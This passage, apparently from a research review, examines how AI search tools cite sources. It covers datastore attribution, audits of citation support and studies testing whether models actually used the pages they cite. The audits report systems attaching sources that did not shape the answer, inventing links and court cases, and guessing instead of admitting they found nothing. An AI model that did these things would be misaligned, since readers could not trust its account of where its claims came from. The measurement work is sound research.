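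SILO's main results use a method called kNN-LM. For each position in the stored text, the datastore contains a vector that represents the preceding words, together with the token that came next. The software looks for stored contexts that resemble the current one, and combines the tokens that followed them with the model's own prediction:

$$p(y \mid x) = \lambda \, p_{\text{store}}(y \mid x) + (1-\lambda) \, p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

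Here $x$ is the text so far, $y$ is a possible next token, and $\lambda$ sets the datastore's share of the prediction. Since every stored token belongs to a known sentence, the developers can see which sentences contributed to a prediction. This is better evidence of origin than an ordinary citation marker because it comes directly from the calculation rather than from text the model generates. But it covers only the datastore's share, and the rest comes from the model's weights.

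If the article about Quill is only in the datastore, the operator can delete it and immediately end its contribution. Publishers can withdraw their work the same way. Without the datastore, SILO was worse than Pythia, a model trained without licensing restrictions, at predicting text unlike SILO's licensed training data. With the datastore, SILO came much closer to Pythia and sometimes did better. The researchers measured how well the model predicted text, not how often it answered questions correctly.

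SILO sorts texts by copyright risk, so it would not necessarily protect Quill. If a blogger repeated the accusation under a permissive licence, it could still end up in the weights. To prevent this, a developer would have to keep damaging claims about people out of the training data, and such claims are much harder to recognise than a licence.

### Does search make answers more accurate?

Being able to trace an answer is less useful if retrieval makes the answer wrong more often. Huang and colleagues compared their memory-based model with a retrieval system, mixing results from a weaker and a stronger search method to vary their quality. The memory-based model did better when the search results were poor, and the retrieval system did better when they were good. Combining the two systems generally worked best. The retrieval system's weaker performance with poor results fits the earlier finding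 that a misleading passage can cause some models to abandon a correct answer.

An answer can also be accurate without being traceable. When Huang and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 about scientific papers without letting it search, it scored 93% for accuracy, but none of its citations matched the right paper. On questions about Wikipedia, 23% of its citations supported its statements, perhaps because the title of a Wikipedia article is often easy to guess from the subject. Huang and colleagues also cite two older studies of chatbots working without search, in which Zuccon and colleagues (2023) found that 86% of the references were invented and Chelli and colleagues (2024) found rates of up to 91%, depending on the chatbot. Those chatbots are now old, and software can catch an invented title by checking it against a list of real titles.

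Wrong answers from memory often seem to be guesses. Chang and colleagues used TrackStar to trace 1,592 of their model's answers that were marked wrong. For 28.5% of them, a training passage supported the model's answer, often because that answer was also right. For example, the expected answer for Ricky Gervais's occupation was "comedian", and the model's was "actor". But most of the influential passages matched only part of the question, such as a first name. A model that has never learned anything about Quill could produce an accusation from such partial matches, and there would be no article to correct.

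A retrieval system can also guess if its search finds nothing useful. But a reader who opens the cited page and finds no mention of Quill has good reason to distrust the answer, while a reader given an uncited guess gets no such warning.

### Private logs, edited pages and what stays in the weights

Retrieval makes it possible to keep a good record of how an answer was produced, but outsiders can rarely see that record. The public sees a few links. The operator may also know which searches the system ran, which pages it fetched and rejected, what the passages contained at the time, and which version of the model it used. Quill would need most of this information to show whether the newspaper or the chatbot made the mistake.

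She would also have trouble finding out how many people had read the accusation. Çetin and colleagues note that there is no public data on chatbot use comparable to Google Trends, so researchers have turned to sources such as Reddit discussions. A court can order a company to hand over conversations, as one did in The New York Times's suit against OpenAI, but few dentists can afford a case like that. Operators also have good reason not to keep every conversation, because the records show what people asked about their health, their money and each other.

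Another difficulty is that once the newspaper corrects its article, the citation in an old answer leads to text that contradicts the answer. A reader who follows the link might conclude that the chatbot invented the accusation. An honest newspaper would note the correction, but a less honest one could change the article without saying so and let the operator take the blame. A web archive might have the original if it saved the page before the change.

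A model can still answer from memory after retrieving pages. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) altered facts in retrieved passages and found that, depending on the model, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers they could classify still gave the original fact. The models were all fairly small, and most cited sources for these answers about as often as for the others.

The same problem could affect the newspaper's corrected article. A model is probably more likely to follow a clear correction than a planted error, so most answers should reflect the correction. But if the model's training data included the original article, a patient may occasionally still read that Quill has lost her licence, next to a link to the corrected article, which says she hasn't.

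## How often do cited pages support what the answer says?

The patient who opens that link will at least see that the page and the answer disagree. Since 2023, researchers and journalists have compared many thousands of AI statements with their cited pages to measure how often this happens. The pages supported about half of the statements in some audits and nearly nine in ten in another. Much of the difference comes from what each audit counted as support, though some products also cite more accurately than others.

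### Two ways to score citations

*Citation recall* is the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the statements they are attached to.

Suppose an answer about a medicine contains ten factual statements and twelve citations. Three statements have one supporting citation each, and three have two each. Another three each cite one page that doesn't support them, and the last cites nothing. The citations fully support six of the ten statements, so recall is 60%. Nine of the twelve citations support their statements, so precision is 75%.

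An answer can score well on one measure and badly on the other. If it cites a page for only one of its ten statements, and that page supports the statement, precision is 100% but recall is 10%. The reader can't check the other nine statements without searching for sources. If the answer cites five pages for every statement and only one of the five supports it, recall is 100% but precision is 20%. The reader can check every statement but has to open many unhelpful pages to do so.

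Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined both measures and added a rule for partial support. In their example, a sentence lists two benefits of cycling, better heart health and lower cholesterol, and cites one page for each. Neither page supports the whole sentence, but together they do, so both citations count as good. Precision is therefore

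$$\text{precision} = \frac{T_{\text{full}} + T_{\text{part}}}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of citations and $T_{\text{full}}$ is the number that support their whole statement. $T_{\text{part}}$ counts partly supporting citations, but only if the statement's citations jointly support all of it and no single one does so alone.

For recall, Liu and colleagues require a citation for almost every statement about the world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because a fact that is obvious to one reader may be new to another. Neither measure tests whether a statement is true. For example, the DLR page that wrongly ranks Saturn second for moons would fully support an answer that repeated the mistake.

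### What the first large audit found

In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to four answer engines. The questions included old Google searches, new posts from a Reddit forum, debate topics and essay questions from the entrance exam for All Souls College, Oxford. Thirty-four trained crowdworkers then compared the answers with the cited pages. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences in the answers (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision).

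| Engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Usefulness rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

YouChat shows how far the two measures can differ. Nearly two thirds of its citations supported the statements they were attached to, but only about one in nine of its statements had a supporting citation. It also received the highest rating for usefulness, while Bing Chat, with the most precise citations, received the lowest. Crowdworkers rated usefulness before they saw any citations, so their ratings did not indicate how well the answers were supported.

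Recall also depended on the question. It averaged 63.4% for searches that a short passage on Wikipedia could answer, but 44.3% for the Oxford essay questions, such as whether the EU could learn anything from the Roman Empire. Few web pages address that question directly. Liu and colleagues suggest that engines tend to write unsupported statements when they have no relevant page to draw on.

They also suspected that some engines scored well on citations because they copied or closely paraphrased their sources. This fits the concern that rewording sources to avoid copyright infringement introduces errors.

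### Do longer reports with more sources do better?

A *deep research* agent runs many searches and writes a long report, often with dozens of sources. In August 2025, *DeepTRACE*, by Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, compared such agents with ordinary answer engines. It tested nine public systems from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Perplexity and You.com on 303 questions, of which 168 were debate questions and the rest came from experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine.

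The researchers used GPT-5 to judge whether each listed page supported each statement. They recorded the results in a grid and compared it with a second grid showing which pages each statement cited. The overlap gives *citation accuracy*, which is close to citation precision. The first grid also shows how many relevant statements had no support on any listed page. This test is more lenient than recall, because a statement passes if any listed page supports it, even if the answer cites a different one.

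For the ordinary answer engines, citation accuracy ranged from 39.8% for GPT-4.5 to 68.3% for You.com. Between 23% and 47% of relevant statements had no support on any listed page.

The deep research agents varied much more. GPT-5's agent performed best, with 79.1% citation accuracy and 12.5% of relevant statements unsupported. You.com's agent listed about three times as many sources, an average of 57, but 74.6% of its relevant statements were unsupported. So a long list of sources is poor evidence that a report is based on them.

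Some of the figures in *DeepTRACE* are hard to believe. The paper reports that 97.5% of the relevant statements from Perplexity's agent were unsupported, but that 58% of the agent's citations were accurate. Both can be true only if nearly all the accurate citations were attached to statements that the judge had classed as irrelevant, a category meant for introductions and pleasantries. The paper also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in a table and 40.3% in the text.

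### Journalists judge answers about the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini 30 common questions, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" Their journalists then assessed 2,709 answers.

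The study found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers. These included claims that the cited source did not support, answers with no sources, and unverifiable statements about sources. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity.

When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini attributed part of its answer to a Radio France programme. The link led to a Telegraph video that contained none of the information. Gemini also presented the programme, which was satire, as news.

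Journalists are well placed to notice when an assistant misrepresents their own reporting. But their employers compete with these products for readers, and the report calls for regulators to act. Each question included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which may have led the assistant to claim to use sources it had not found. The journalists judged whole answers, so one serious fault could count against an answer whose other citations were fine.

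### Three audits of AI Overviews

*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* describes larger tests of Google's AI Overviews. Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, ran them for The New York Times on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. In early 2026, about 91% of the overviews it could assess gave the correct answer, but only 39% were correct and had every claim supported by the cited sources. Overall, the cited sources supported 67% of the individual claims. A Google spokesperson objected that people do not usually search for such questions and that some of the reference answers were wrong.

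Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) found in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* that the cited pages supported 89% of the facts checked, either explicitly or in broader terms. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, they entered 55,393 searches that were trending in the United States and collected 7,583 overviews. A model split these into single facts and checked 98,020 of them against the cited pages.

Xu and colleagues found no mention of 7% of the claims on any page they could read. One of these claims was that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on AXS. A cited page contradicted another 2.7%, including a claim that the Artemis II spacecraft would orbit the Moon, when the page described a flyby. For the remaining 1.4%, the cited pages contradicted each other.

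In the most recent audit, *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) searched Google between 16 and 18 September 2026 for 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations. They could check 12,175 cited statements, and an automated classifier judged that a cited page supported 47.1% of them. After correcting for the classifier's mistakes, they estimated the share at 56.7%. In one unsupported case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. Google's AI overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

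| Audit | Questions | Text used for checking | Judge | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oumi | Difficult factual questions | Passages highlighted by the links, with page titles and addresses | HallOumi++ | 67% of claims |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | All readable pages cited anywhere in the overview | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 89% of claims |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions, many of them long | Pages cited for the particular statement | HallOumi | 47% of checkable cited statements, or 57% after correction |

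The audits' results differ even on health. In Xu and colleagues' sample, the pages supported 94.8% of the claims in health overviews, the highest share for any topic. Their sample included only 74 such overviews, and trending searches are probably simpler than HealthBench questions. But question length alone doesn't explain the gap, because Agnoli and colleagues' results stayed similar when they kept only single questions of 44 words or fewer. The rules for checking probably matter more. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page in the overview's list, while Agnoli and colleagues required it from a page cited for that statement.

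Even the lower figure excludes another 4,996 factual statements that Agnoli and colleagues found with no citation. These would count as unsupported under citation recall, and including them lowers the share of supported statements to about 33%, or 40% with the correction.

On the other hand, Xu and colleagues' figure of 11% unsupported claims may be too high. Weather overviews used live figures from Google's data feeds, and the cited pages had changed by the time the researchers read them. Their software also skipped social media and video sites. If those sites supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%.

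### Medicine and law

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a tool called SourceCheckup to test whether the sources models cite support their medical answers. They tested seven models on 800 questions and compared about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half of responses were not fully supported.

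(Xu and colleagues cite what appears to be this study for the claim that 50% to 90% of *statements* lacked full support. People who study citations can also misreport a source.)

Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well an overview's citations supported its statements and how well it scored on accuracy and completeness when GPT-4.1 graded it against criteria that doctors had written for each question. Overviews without any citations scored about as well as the others. This may mean that the text draws little on the cited pages.

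For 2,065 of the questions, doctors had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim that an answer should avoid. The overview made at least one such claim for 22.2% of these questions. About 18% of overviews on high-risk questions cited nothing, compared with 6% on low-risk ones.

A real court decision can still be a bad authority for a lawyer to cite. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put just over 200 legal questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and assessed the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, and GPT-4 without a legal database hallucinated more often.

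LexisNexis had advertised that its linked citations were free of hallucinations. That could be literally true if every link opened a real document, but a lawyer also needs the document to support the answer and still be good law. One answer from the LexisNexis tool relied on the abortion ruling *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. Another tool described a provision of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist.

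These tests date from 2024, and the companies have since updated their products. The tests still show why access to a trusted database isn't enough. The tools searched real legal documents but made errors when choosing, reading or describing them.

### References that do not exist

A model without search can invent a whole reference, as the older studies by Zuccon and Chelli found. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which two New York lawyers filed a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. In 2023 a judge fined them and their firm $5,000. By the end of 2025, judges in several countries had dealt with hundreds of filings containing invented material.

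AI search tools can still link to pages that do not exist, although web search should make this rarer because the system can copy the address of a page it has just fetched. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism's *AI search has a citation problem* reports such links in a test of eight tools. The researchers gave the tools excerpts from articles by twenty news publishers and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and link. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among its first three results.

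The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the 1,600 queries. Of 200 links from Grok 3, then a test version, 154 led to error pages. Gemini gave a completely correct answer for only one article. Paid versions were no more reliable than free ones, and some gave wrong answers more confidently. Some links led to copies of an article on other sites, so a reader could see the right text but not who had published it first.

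The test measured whether the tools could identify the source of a pasted paragraph. People rarely ask for this, so the error rate is weak evidence of how often cited pages support the tools' ordinary answers. The tools often guessed instead of saying they had not found the article. Microsoft's Copilot declined to answer more often than the others, which was better than guessing.

As with invented titles, software can catch an invented link or case number by looking it up. An operator could run this check before showing the link, although an error page doesn't prove that a model made up the address, since publishers also move and delete articles. Checking whether an existing page supports a particular sentence is much harder.

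### How reliable are automated judges?

An *entailment check* is an automated test of whether a passage implies a statement. Large audits depend on these checks because almost no one could pay people to read the sources for 98,020 claims. But a language model runs the check, and it can misread a page just as the answer engine can.

Agnoli and colleagues' classifier agreed with human coders on 81 of 100 statements. That is close to how often people agreed with each other in Liu and colleagues' audit, where pairs of crowdworkers matched a little over 82% of the time, though on somewhat different tasks. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues report a correlation of 0.62 between GPT-5 and human judgments, which would also mean roughly 81% agreement if about half of the statements were supported.

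The classifier's error rate of one in five matters more because its mistakes in Agnoli and colleagues' sample mostly went in one direction. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, the people thought the page supported the statement, but the classifier did not label it as supported. The classifier was too strict, so the researchers corrected for this.

Let $p$ be the true share of supported statements, $r$ the share of these that the classifier recognises, and $s$ the share of unsupported statements that it recognises. The share it labels as supported, $q$, includes the supported statements it gets right and the unsupported ones it wrongly accepts:

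$$q = rp + (1-s)(1-p) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = \frac{q+s-1}{r+s-1}$$

The human coders judged 67 of the 100 statements supported and 33 unsupported. The classifier matched them on 51 of the supported statements and 30 of the unsupported ones. With $r = 51/67$, $s = 30/33$ and $q = 0.471$, the formula gives 56.7%. However, $r$ and $s$ come from only 100 statements, so the true figure could plausibly lie between 45% and 69%.

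Xu and colleagues' judge looks better, since human reviewers agreed with 98 of 100 verdicts. But the sample contained 20 verdicts for each of five labels, and the judge was too generous in both of the verdicts it got wrong. One of the 20 claims it labelled as clearly supported should have received a lower grade. If that rate held for all 83,000 claims with the label, more than 4,000 were graded too high, though some of those would still count as supported. The software that split overviews into claims also missed about one fact in six, and nobody checked those facts against the sources.

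Oumi had a person check its judge on only 25 overviews. The company also has a commercial interest in the result, because it made the judge and promotes the underlying technology.

Even a perfect judge would need the right text to check a citation. Oumi looked only at the passages that Google's links highlighted, so it may have missed support elsewhere on the page. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues excluded roughly 15% of links because their software could not read the pages, often due to a paywall.

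Automated judges are therefore good enough to show that unsupported statements are common, and probably to compare two systems if the difference is large. Their scores are weak evidence that one product is three percentage points better than another.

### Has support improved?

The headline figures for supported statements are 51.5% in 2023, 67% in early 2026, 89% that spring and 47% in September. These figures measure different things and come from different questions, judges and products, so AI Overviews probably didn't improve that much by April and then lose nearly half their support by the autumn.

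The same audit can look better or worse depending on whether it counts claims or whole answers. Xu and colleagues found support for 89% of claims, but only 41.9% of the overviews they checked had support for every claim. The audit of news assistants instead counts answers with a significant problem, and journalists decide which problems are significant.

A better way to look for progress is to repeat a test with the same questions and the same judge. Oumi did this for AI Overviews before and after Google replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3. The Decoder reports that in tests on 4,326 searches, the answers became more accurate between October 2025 and February 2026, but the share of correct answers that readers could not verify through the links rose from 37% to 56%.

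So a better model can give more correct answers while its citations get worse. Gemini 3 may be able to answer more questions from its training, and do so without finding a page that supports the answer. Or Google may have changed which passages its links highlight. That would lower Oumi's score even if the full pages supported the answers as well as before. Google says the study has "serious holes".

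When the BBC repeated its own test of news assistants, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in the first study, published in February 2025, to 37% a few months later. These figures cover every kind of issue, including missing context and opinion presented as fact, so they don't measure how much the sourcing improved. The comparison is also less exact because the BBC used the free versions of all four assistants in the second round.

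There is some progress, but no clear trend, in how often cited pages support the answers. The best result in *DeepTRACE*, for GPT-5's deep research agent, suggests that a system can cite much better than most did in 2025. The worst recent result, for health questions, comes from a product that people see without choosing to use it.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 are the newest models these audits identify by version. Agnoli and colleagues tested whatever model Google was using for AI Overviews in mid-September 2026. None of the audits covers models released since then, but Agnoli and colleagues have published their code and data, so other researchers can ask the same questions again when Google changes the model.

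## Did the model use the source it cites?

Comparing an answer with its cited page shows whether the page supports the answer, but not whether the model used the page to write it. A model can write a statement from memory and then attach a page that agrees with it, which researchers call *post-rationalisation*. An auditor who makes only this comparison would count that citation as a success.

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the source influenced the statement as well as supporting it. Audits that check only for support don't test for influence, and systems that look for citations after finishing the answer can't meet this condition.

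Abbas and colleagues borrow two terms for this distinction from Worledge and colleagues (2024). A source *corroborates* a statement that it agrees with, and *contributes* to a statement that it helped produce. Neither implies the other. If a model misreads a page about a flyby of the Moon and writes that the spacecraft will orbit the Moon, the page contributed to the statement but doesn't corroborate it.

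Causal influence is hard to define when a fact is both in the model's weights and on the page, because two reasonable tests can give opposite results. Suppose a model has learned that Berlin is Germany's capital and also retrieves a page containing the same fact. If a researcher removes the page, the model still writes "Berlin", so the page seems to have made no difference. If the researcher instead changes "Berlin" to "Bonn" on the page, the model may write "Bonn", so the page seems to have decided the answer.

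*ProvenAI* (2026), a method for tracing the evidence behind answers, uses a removal test. Wallat and colleagues suggest two other tests. If someone alters the relevant information in a cited document, the model should change its statement or rely on different evidence. If someone adds irrelevant material, the citation should stay where it was. A citation that fails either test is suspect, but passing both doesn't prove that it is faithful.

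### Planting words in the wrong passage

Khan and Bhuyan tested whether irrelevant material can change which passage a model cites. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, a question and five retrieved passages. They told it to answer only from the passages and to end every sentence with exactly one citation. When they asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage from an article about him.

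The researchers then copied four words from the model's answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", and added them to the end of another retrieved passage, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. A fixed rule selects the four consecutive words with the most letters, so the researchers can't pick convenient ones. When they asked the question again, the model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon summary. The article about Ledger was still among the passages and still supported the answer, but the cartoon summary didn't support it because the added words stop before naming the role.

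A model might sometimes cite the altered passage even without the planted words, so Khan and Bhuyan subtract the rate at which that happens:

$$\text{effect of planting} = P(\text{cites passage} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cites passage} \mid \text{not planted})$$

In the main version of the test, they plant words only in passages that the model did not cite the first time. They also run the model so that the same input always produces the same output, which means that taking the words out restores the original answer and the control rate is zero. On Natural Questions, the citation moved to the altered passage for 52 of 371 claims, or 14.0%. The rates were 9.1% and 14.8% on two other sets of questions based on Wikipedia, but 2.9% on a set based on ordinary web pages.

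The control matters more when the researchers plant the words in a passage that the answer already cites for a different sentence. Because they selected passages that the model already cited, it cited them every time without the planted words. With the planted words, the model's new answer cited them at least once in 79% to 90% of cases, so this high rate doesn't by itself show widespread post-rationalisation.

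Wallat and colleagues, who devised the planting test, reported in 2024 that Cohere's 104-billion-parameter model Command R+ cited the altered passage 57% of the time when it was relevant but previously uncited. They ran no control, but that probably doesn't explain why the figure is so much higher than 14%. Command R+ attaches citations to short phrases, such as "Emperor Penguin", and they planted those exact phrases. They also counted only the new answers in which they could find the phrase again.

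The test shows that a few matching words can move a citation to a passage that had nothing to do with the answer. It doesn't show that the original citation was unfaithful, because the model may well have taken Ledger's name from the right article the first time. Khan and Bhuyan therefore go too far in interpreting their result as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven. The test can also miss unfaithful citations, because a model could write Ledger's name from memory and keep citing the article about him.

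Khan and Bhuyan mention that a model that has to answer from the passages might just be following instructions when it cites one that now contains its words. This alternative interpretation is unconvincing for a fragment as incomplete as the one about Ledger, but other fragments may contain more of the claim, and nobody has checked the flagged cases by hand.

They also tested whether rewarding correct answers makes citations more faithful. Three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, were trained from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning, in which a program mainly rewards answers that match a reference. On Natural Questions, the agents followed the planted words for 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7% of claims, compared with 14.0% for the original model. None improved detectably on any set of questions, and R-Search got worse on one by 3 percentage points.

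This makes sense, because an agent that gives the right answer but cites the wrong passage still receives the full reward. However, the samples were too small to detect a change of less than about 7 points. Khan and Bhuyan also gave the agents fixed passages, although the agents had learned to run their own searches, so they may cite differently in normal use.

### Changing a fact on the page

Abbas and colleagues look for a year or another number that appears in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages, replace it with a false one throughout the passages, and ask the question again. If the model gives the false number, it used the passages, but if it gives the original, it relied on memory, because that number no longer appears in its input.

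In one case, researchers changed 1977 to 1952 in passages about the film *Smokey and the Bandit* and asked who played Snowman. Qwen2.5-7B named Jerry Reed, still dated the film to 1977, and cited three of the passages. In another, they changed the year of the first iPhone, and the model answered that Apple released it on June 29, 1967. That date is obviously wrong, but the citations correctly show where the year came from.

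Larger models tended to rely on memory more often. Within the Qwen family, the share of answers that kept the original number rose from 1.2% for the smallest model (half a billion parameters) to 13.3% for the largest (about 15 billion). Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate of the six models, 15.7%, nearly twice that of the Qwen model closest to it in size.

These rates depend heavily on how far the researchers move a date:

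| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (the main test) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model that doesn't date a film to 1850 may have read its source properly and rejected it as obviously wrong. Abbas and colleagues accept that their test partly measures good judgement, and consider the smallest change the closest to a pure test of where an answer came from. The rate also depended on the prompt, rising from 5.4% to 12.6% when they showed Qwen2.5-7B four examples of cited answers instead of none.

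An early version of the test also exaggerated the problem because it changed numbers in the passages but not in their titles. A model could read the true year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics", and the researchers would wrongly attribute its answer to memory. Correcting this reduced the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

The largest Qwen model sometimes gave the false number along with an objection to it. When the passages dated the last season of *Jersey Shore* to 2029, its answer repeated the year but included a warning that the source might contain an error, which tells a reader more than a citation marker does. About a quarter of its answers included objections like this, while the other models' answers almost never did.

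The test covers only answers that share a number with their sources. About 70% of the short factual answers did, but fewer than a quarter of the long explanations and lists did. The test also can't resolve the puzzle about Berlin and Bonn. For 220 claims, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the right number without any passages, yet it followed the edited, false passages for 191 of them. In normal use, the passages and the model's memory would have agreed, so the answer would have been the same whichever one the model relied on.

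### What can removing a passage show?

*Context attribution* methods estimate how much each part of the input affected the output. The simplest removes one passage, $d$, and measures how much less probable the original statement, $s$, becomes:

$$\text{influence}(d) = \log p(s \mid q, C) - \log p(s \mid q, C \setminus \{d\})$$

Here $q$ is the question and $C$ is the full set of passages. ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes many random combinations of material instead. It then fits a simple statistical model to find the few parts whose removal matters most. According to Abbas and colleagues, this takes 32 to 256 passes through the language model for each claim.

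With 64 random removals per claim, ContextCite scored 0.507 at distinguishing claims that came from memory from those that came from the passages. The score is the probability that a method ranks a random memory-based claim as more suspicious than a random passage-based one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

ContextCite measures how much a passage adds to a statement's probability. It can do this correctly and still give a low score to a passage the model used. If three passages give the same date, removing one changes the probability little, even if the model took the date from that one. Removing a passage also changes little if the model has memorized the date.

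Abbas and colleagues did better by comparing the model's predictions at the exact position of the number, with and without the passages. This method scored between 0.70 and 0.88, depending on the model. But it mostly detects whether the model already knew the number, not whether it used that knowledge. Among claims that Qwen2.5-7B could answer without passages, the score fell to 0.65. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, and Abbas and colleagues note that closed frontier models do not expose them.

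### Why do entailment checks miss it?

A post-rationalised citation normally passes an entailment check, because the model has chosen a passage that agrees with what it had already written. Even a perfect checker would pass it. If one model copies a date from a page and another generates it from training and then cites the same page, the checker receives identical text in both cases.

Abbas and colleagues found that entailment checks did no better than chance at telling memory-based claims from passage-based ones. They attribute this to the problem just described, but their experiment seems to reveal a different weakness in the checks. They had removed the original number from every passage, so the memory-based claims no longer agreed with the passages they cited. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 memory-based claims cited a passage that contained the claim's number. A competent checker should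 have detected this, but the main checker gave these claims a higher average support score than the passage-based ones, 0.33 against 0.21.

The checkers were small models, and they apparently responded more to a shared subject than to a changed year. A stronger checker would probably catch most of the mismatches in this experiment. It still couldn't detect post-rationalisation when the page and the model's memory agree, so even a product with perfect support rates could be answering largely from memory.

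### What happens inside the model?

Van Dort and Heuss looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that determine whether it adds a citation. They used *activation patching*, which involves running a model on two prompts, copying some of its intermediate values (activations) from one run into the other, and observing how the output changes. One prompt contained a relevant document, such as the sentence about Kampala being the capital of Uganda, and the other contained an irrelevant sentence with the same structure.

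After the answer, the model could either open a citation with a bracket or end the sentence with a full stop. Let $D$ be the strength of its preference for the bracket. The effect of copying an activation from the relevant run into the irrelevant one is then

$$\text{score} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{irrelevant}}}{D_{\text{relevant}} - D_{\text{irrelevant}}}$$

A score of 1 means the copied activation fully restored the preference for citing, and a score of 0 means it had no effect.

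The model's decision to cite the document depended heavily on matching names. An early layer processed "Uganda" in the document, and the model carried the result forward to "Uganda" in the question. The question was the same in both runs, but changing the activation at its "Uganda" could restore or break the citation. If the model cited the document because it had taken "Kampala" from it, the activations at the answer itself should have been among the most decisive, but they were not.

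Van Dort and Heuss could also adjust whether the model cited a source without changing much else. Strengthening the relevant components by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations and barely affected the answers. Weakening a stricter selection of components removed 9 of 13 citations that should not have been there.

Name matching might explain why a citation could switch to the Batman cartoon, whose summary mentioned Batman and the Joker, the names in the question. But the Batman example came from a different model. In van Dort and Heuss's prompts, the irrelevant document was also about a different subject, so the model could choose which document to cite by matching names alone. It might rely on more than names when several documents discuss the same subject. The researchers also did not trace how the model produces its answers, so their suggestion that answering and citing run in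 parallel is an inference.

### Why is a fairly good detector not good enough?

A detector has to find a small number of memory-based claims among many others. As an illustration, suppose a model makes 1,000 cited claims and writes 82 of them from memory, which is the rate for Qwen2.5-7B in the main substitution test. Suppose also that a detector classifies 80% of each group correctly. It flags about 66 of the 82 memory-based claims, but also about 184 of the other 918. The share of flags that are right is

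$$\frac{0.8 \times 82}{0.8 \times 82 + 0.2 \times 918} \approx 0.26$$

The detector raises about 250 flags, about 66 of them correct, and misses 16 memory-based claims. For half of its flags to be correct, it would have to wrongly flag only about 7% of the passage-based claims instead of 20%, while still catching as many memory-based ones.

Whether 26% is good enough depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing a memory-based claim is $c$ times as bad as raising a false alarm, Abbas and colleagues calculate that flagging is worthwhile only if more than $1/(1+c)$ of flags are correct. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which is above Abbas and colleagues' best result of 45%. If a miss is three times as bad, the threshold is 25%, which the detector in the illustration would just pass.

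Even then, if a quarter of all citations carried warnings and most of those were mistaken, a reader would soon ignore the warnings. An auditor could make better use of the same detector. Checking the 250 flagged claims would turn up about 66 that came from memory, compared with about 20 in a random sample of the same size.

### Do larger models behave the same way?

Khan and Bhuyan, Abbas and colleagues, and van Dort and Heuss all used open models of at most about 15 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The substitution test only requires editing some passages and asking again, so anyone with access to a commercial model could run it on that model. The closest experiments on frontier models measure related behaviour but don't test whether citations are faithful.

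Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put one false sentence before each factual question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. When the models had given their own answer earlier in the conversation, the rate fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5. They were more likely to keep their own answer when the subject was well known.

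These results suggest that a substitution test on frontier models would find that they rely fairly little on memory if they read a short page before answering, and more if they have already committed to an answer. Search agents often start with an answer. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) traced the searches of several large open models, including versions of DeepSeek and Kimi. In more than half of the searches, the key information first appeared in the model's reasoning rather than in retrieved text. When a search did return evidence for the right answer, the models used it less than a third of the time.

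An agent that searches for its own guess may then cite a page that confirms it. This isn't necessarily post-rationalisation, because the page could have changed the agent's answer. The agents didn't ignore their search results. When the researchers removed all documents supporting the right answers, average accuracy fell to 6.2%, below the 26.1% the models achieved without searching.

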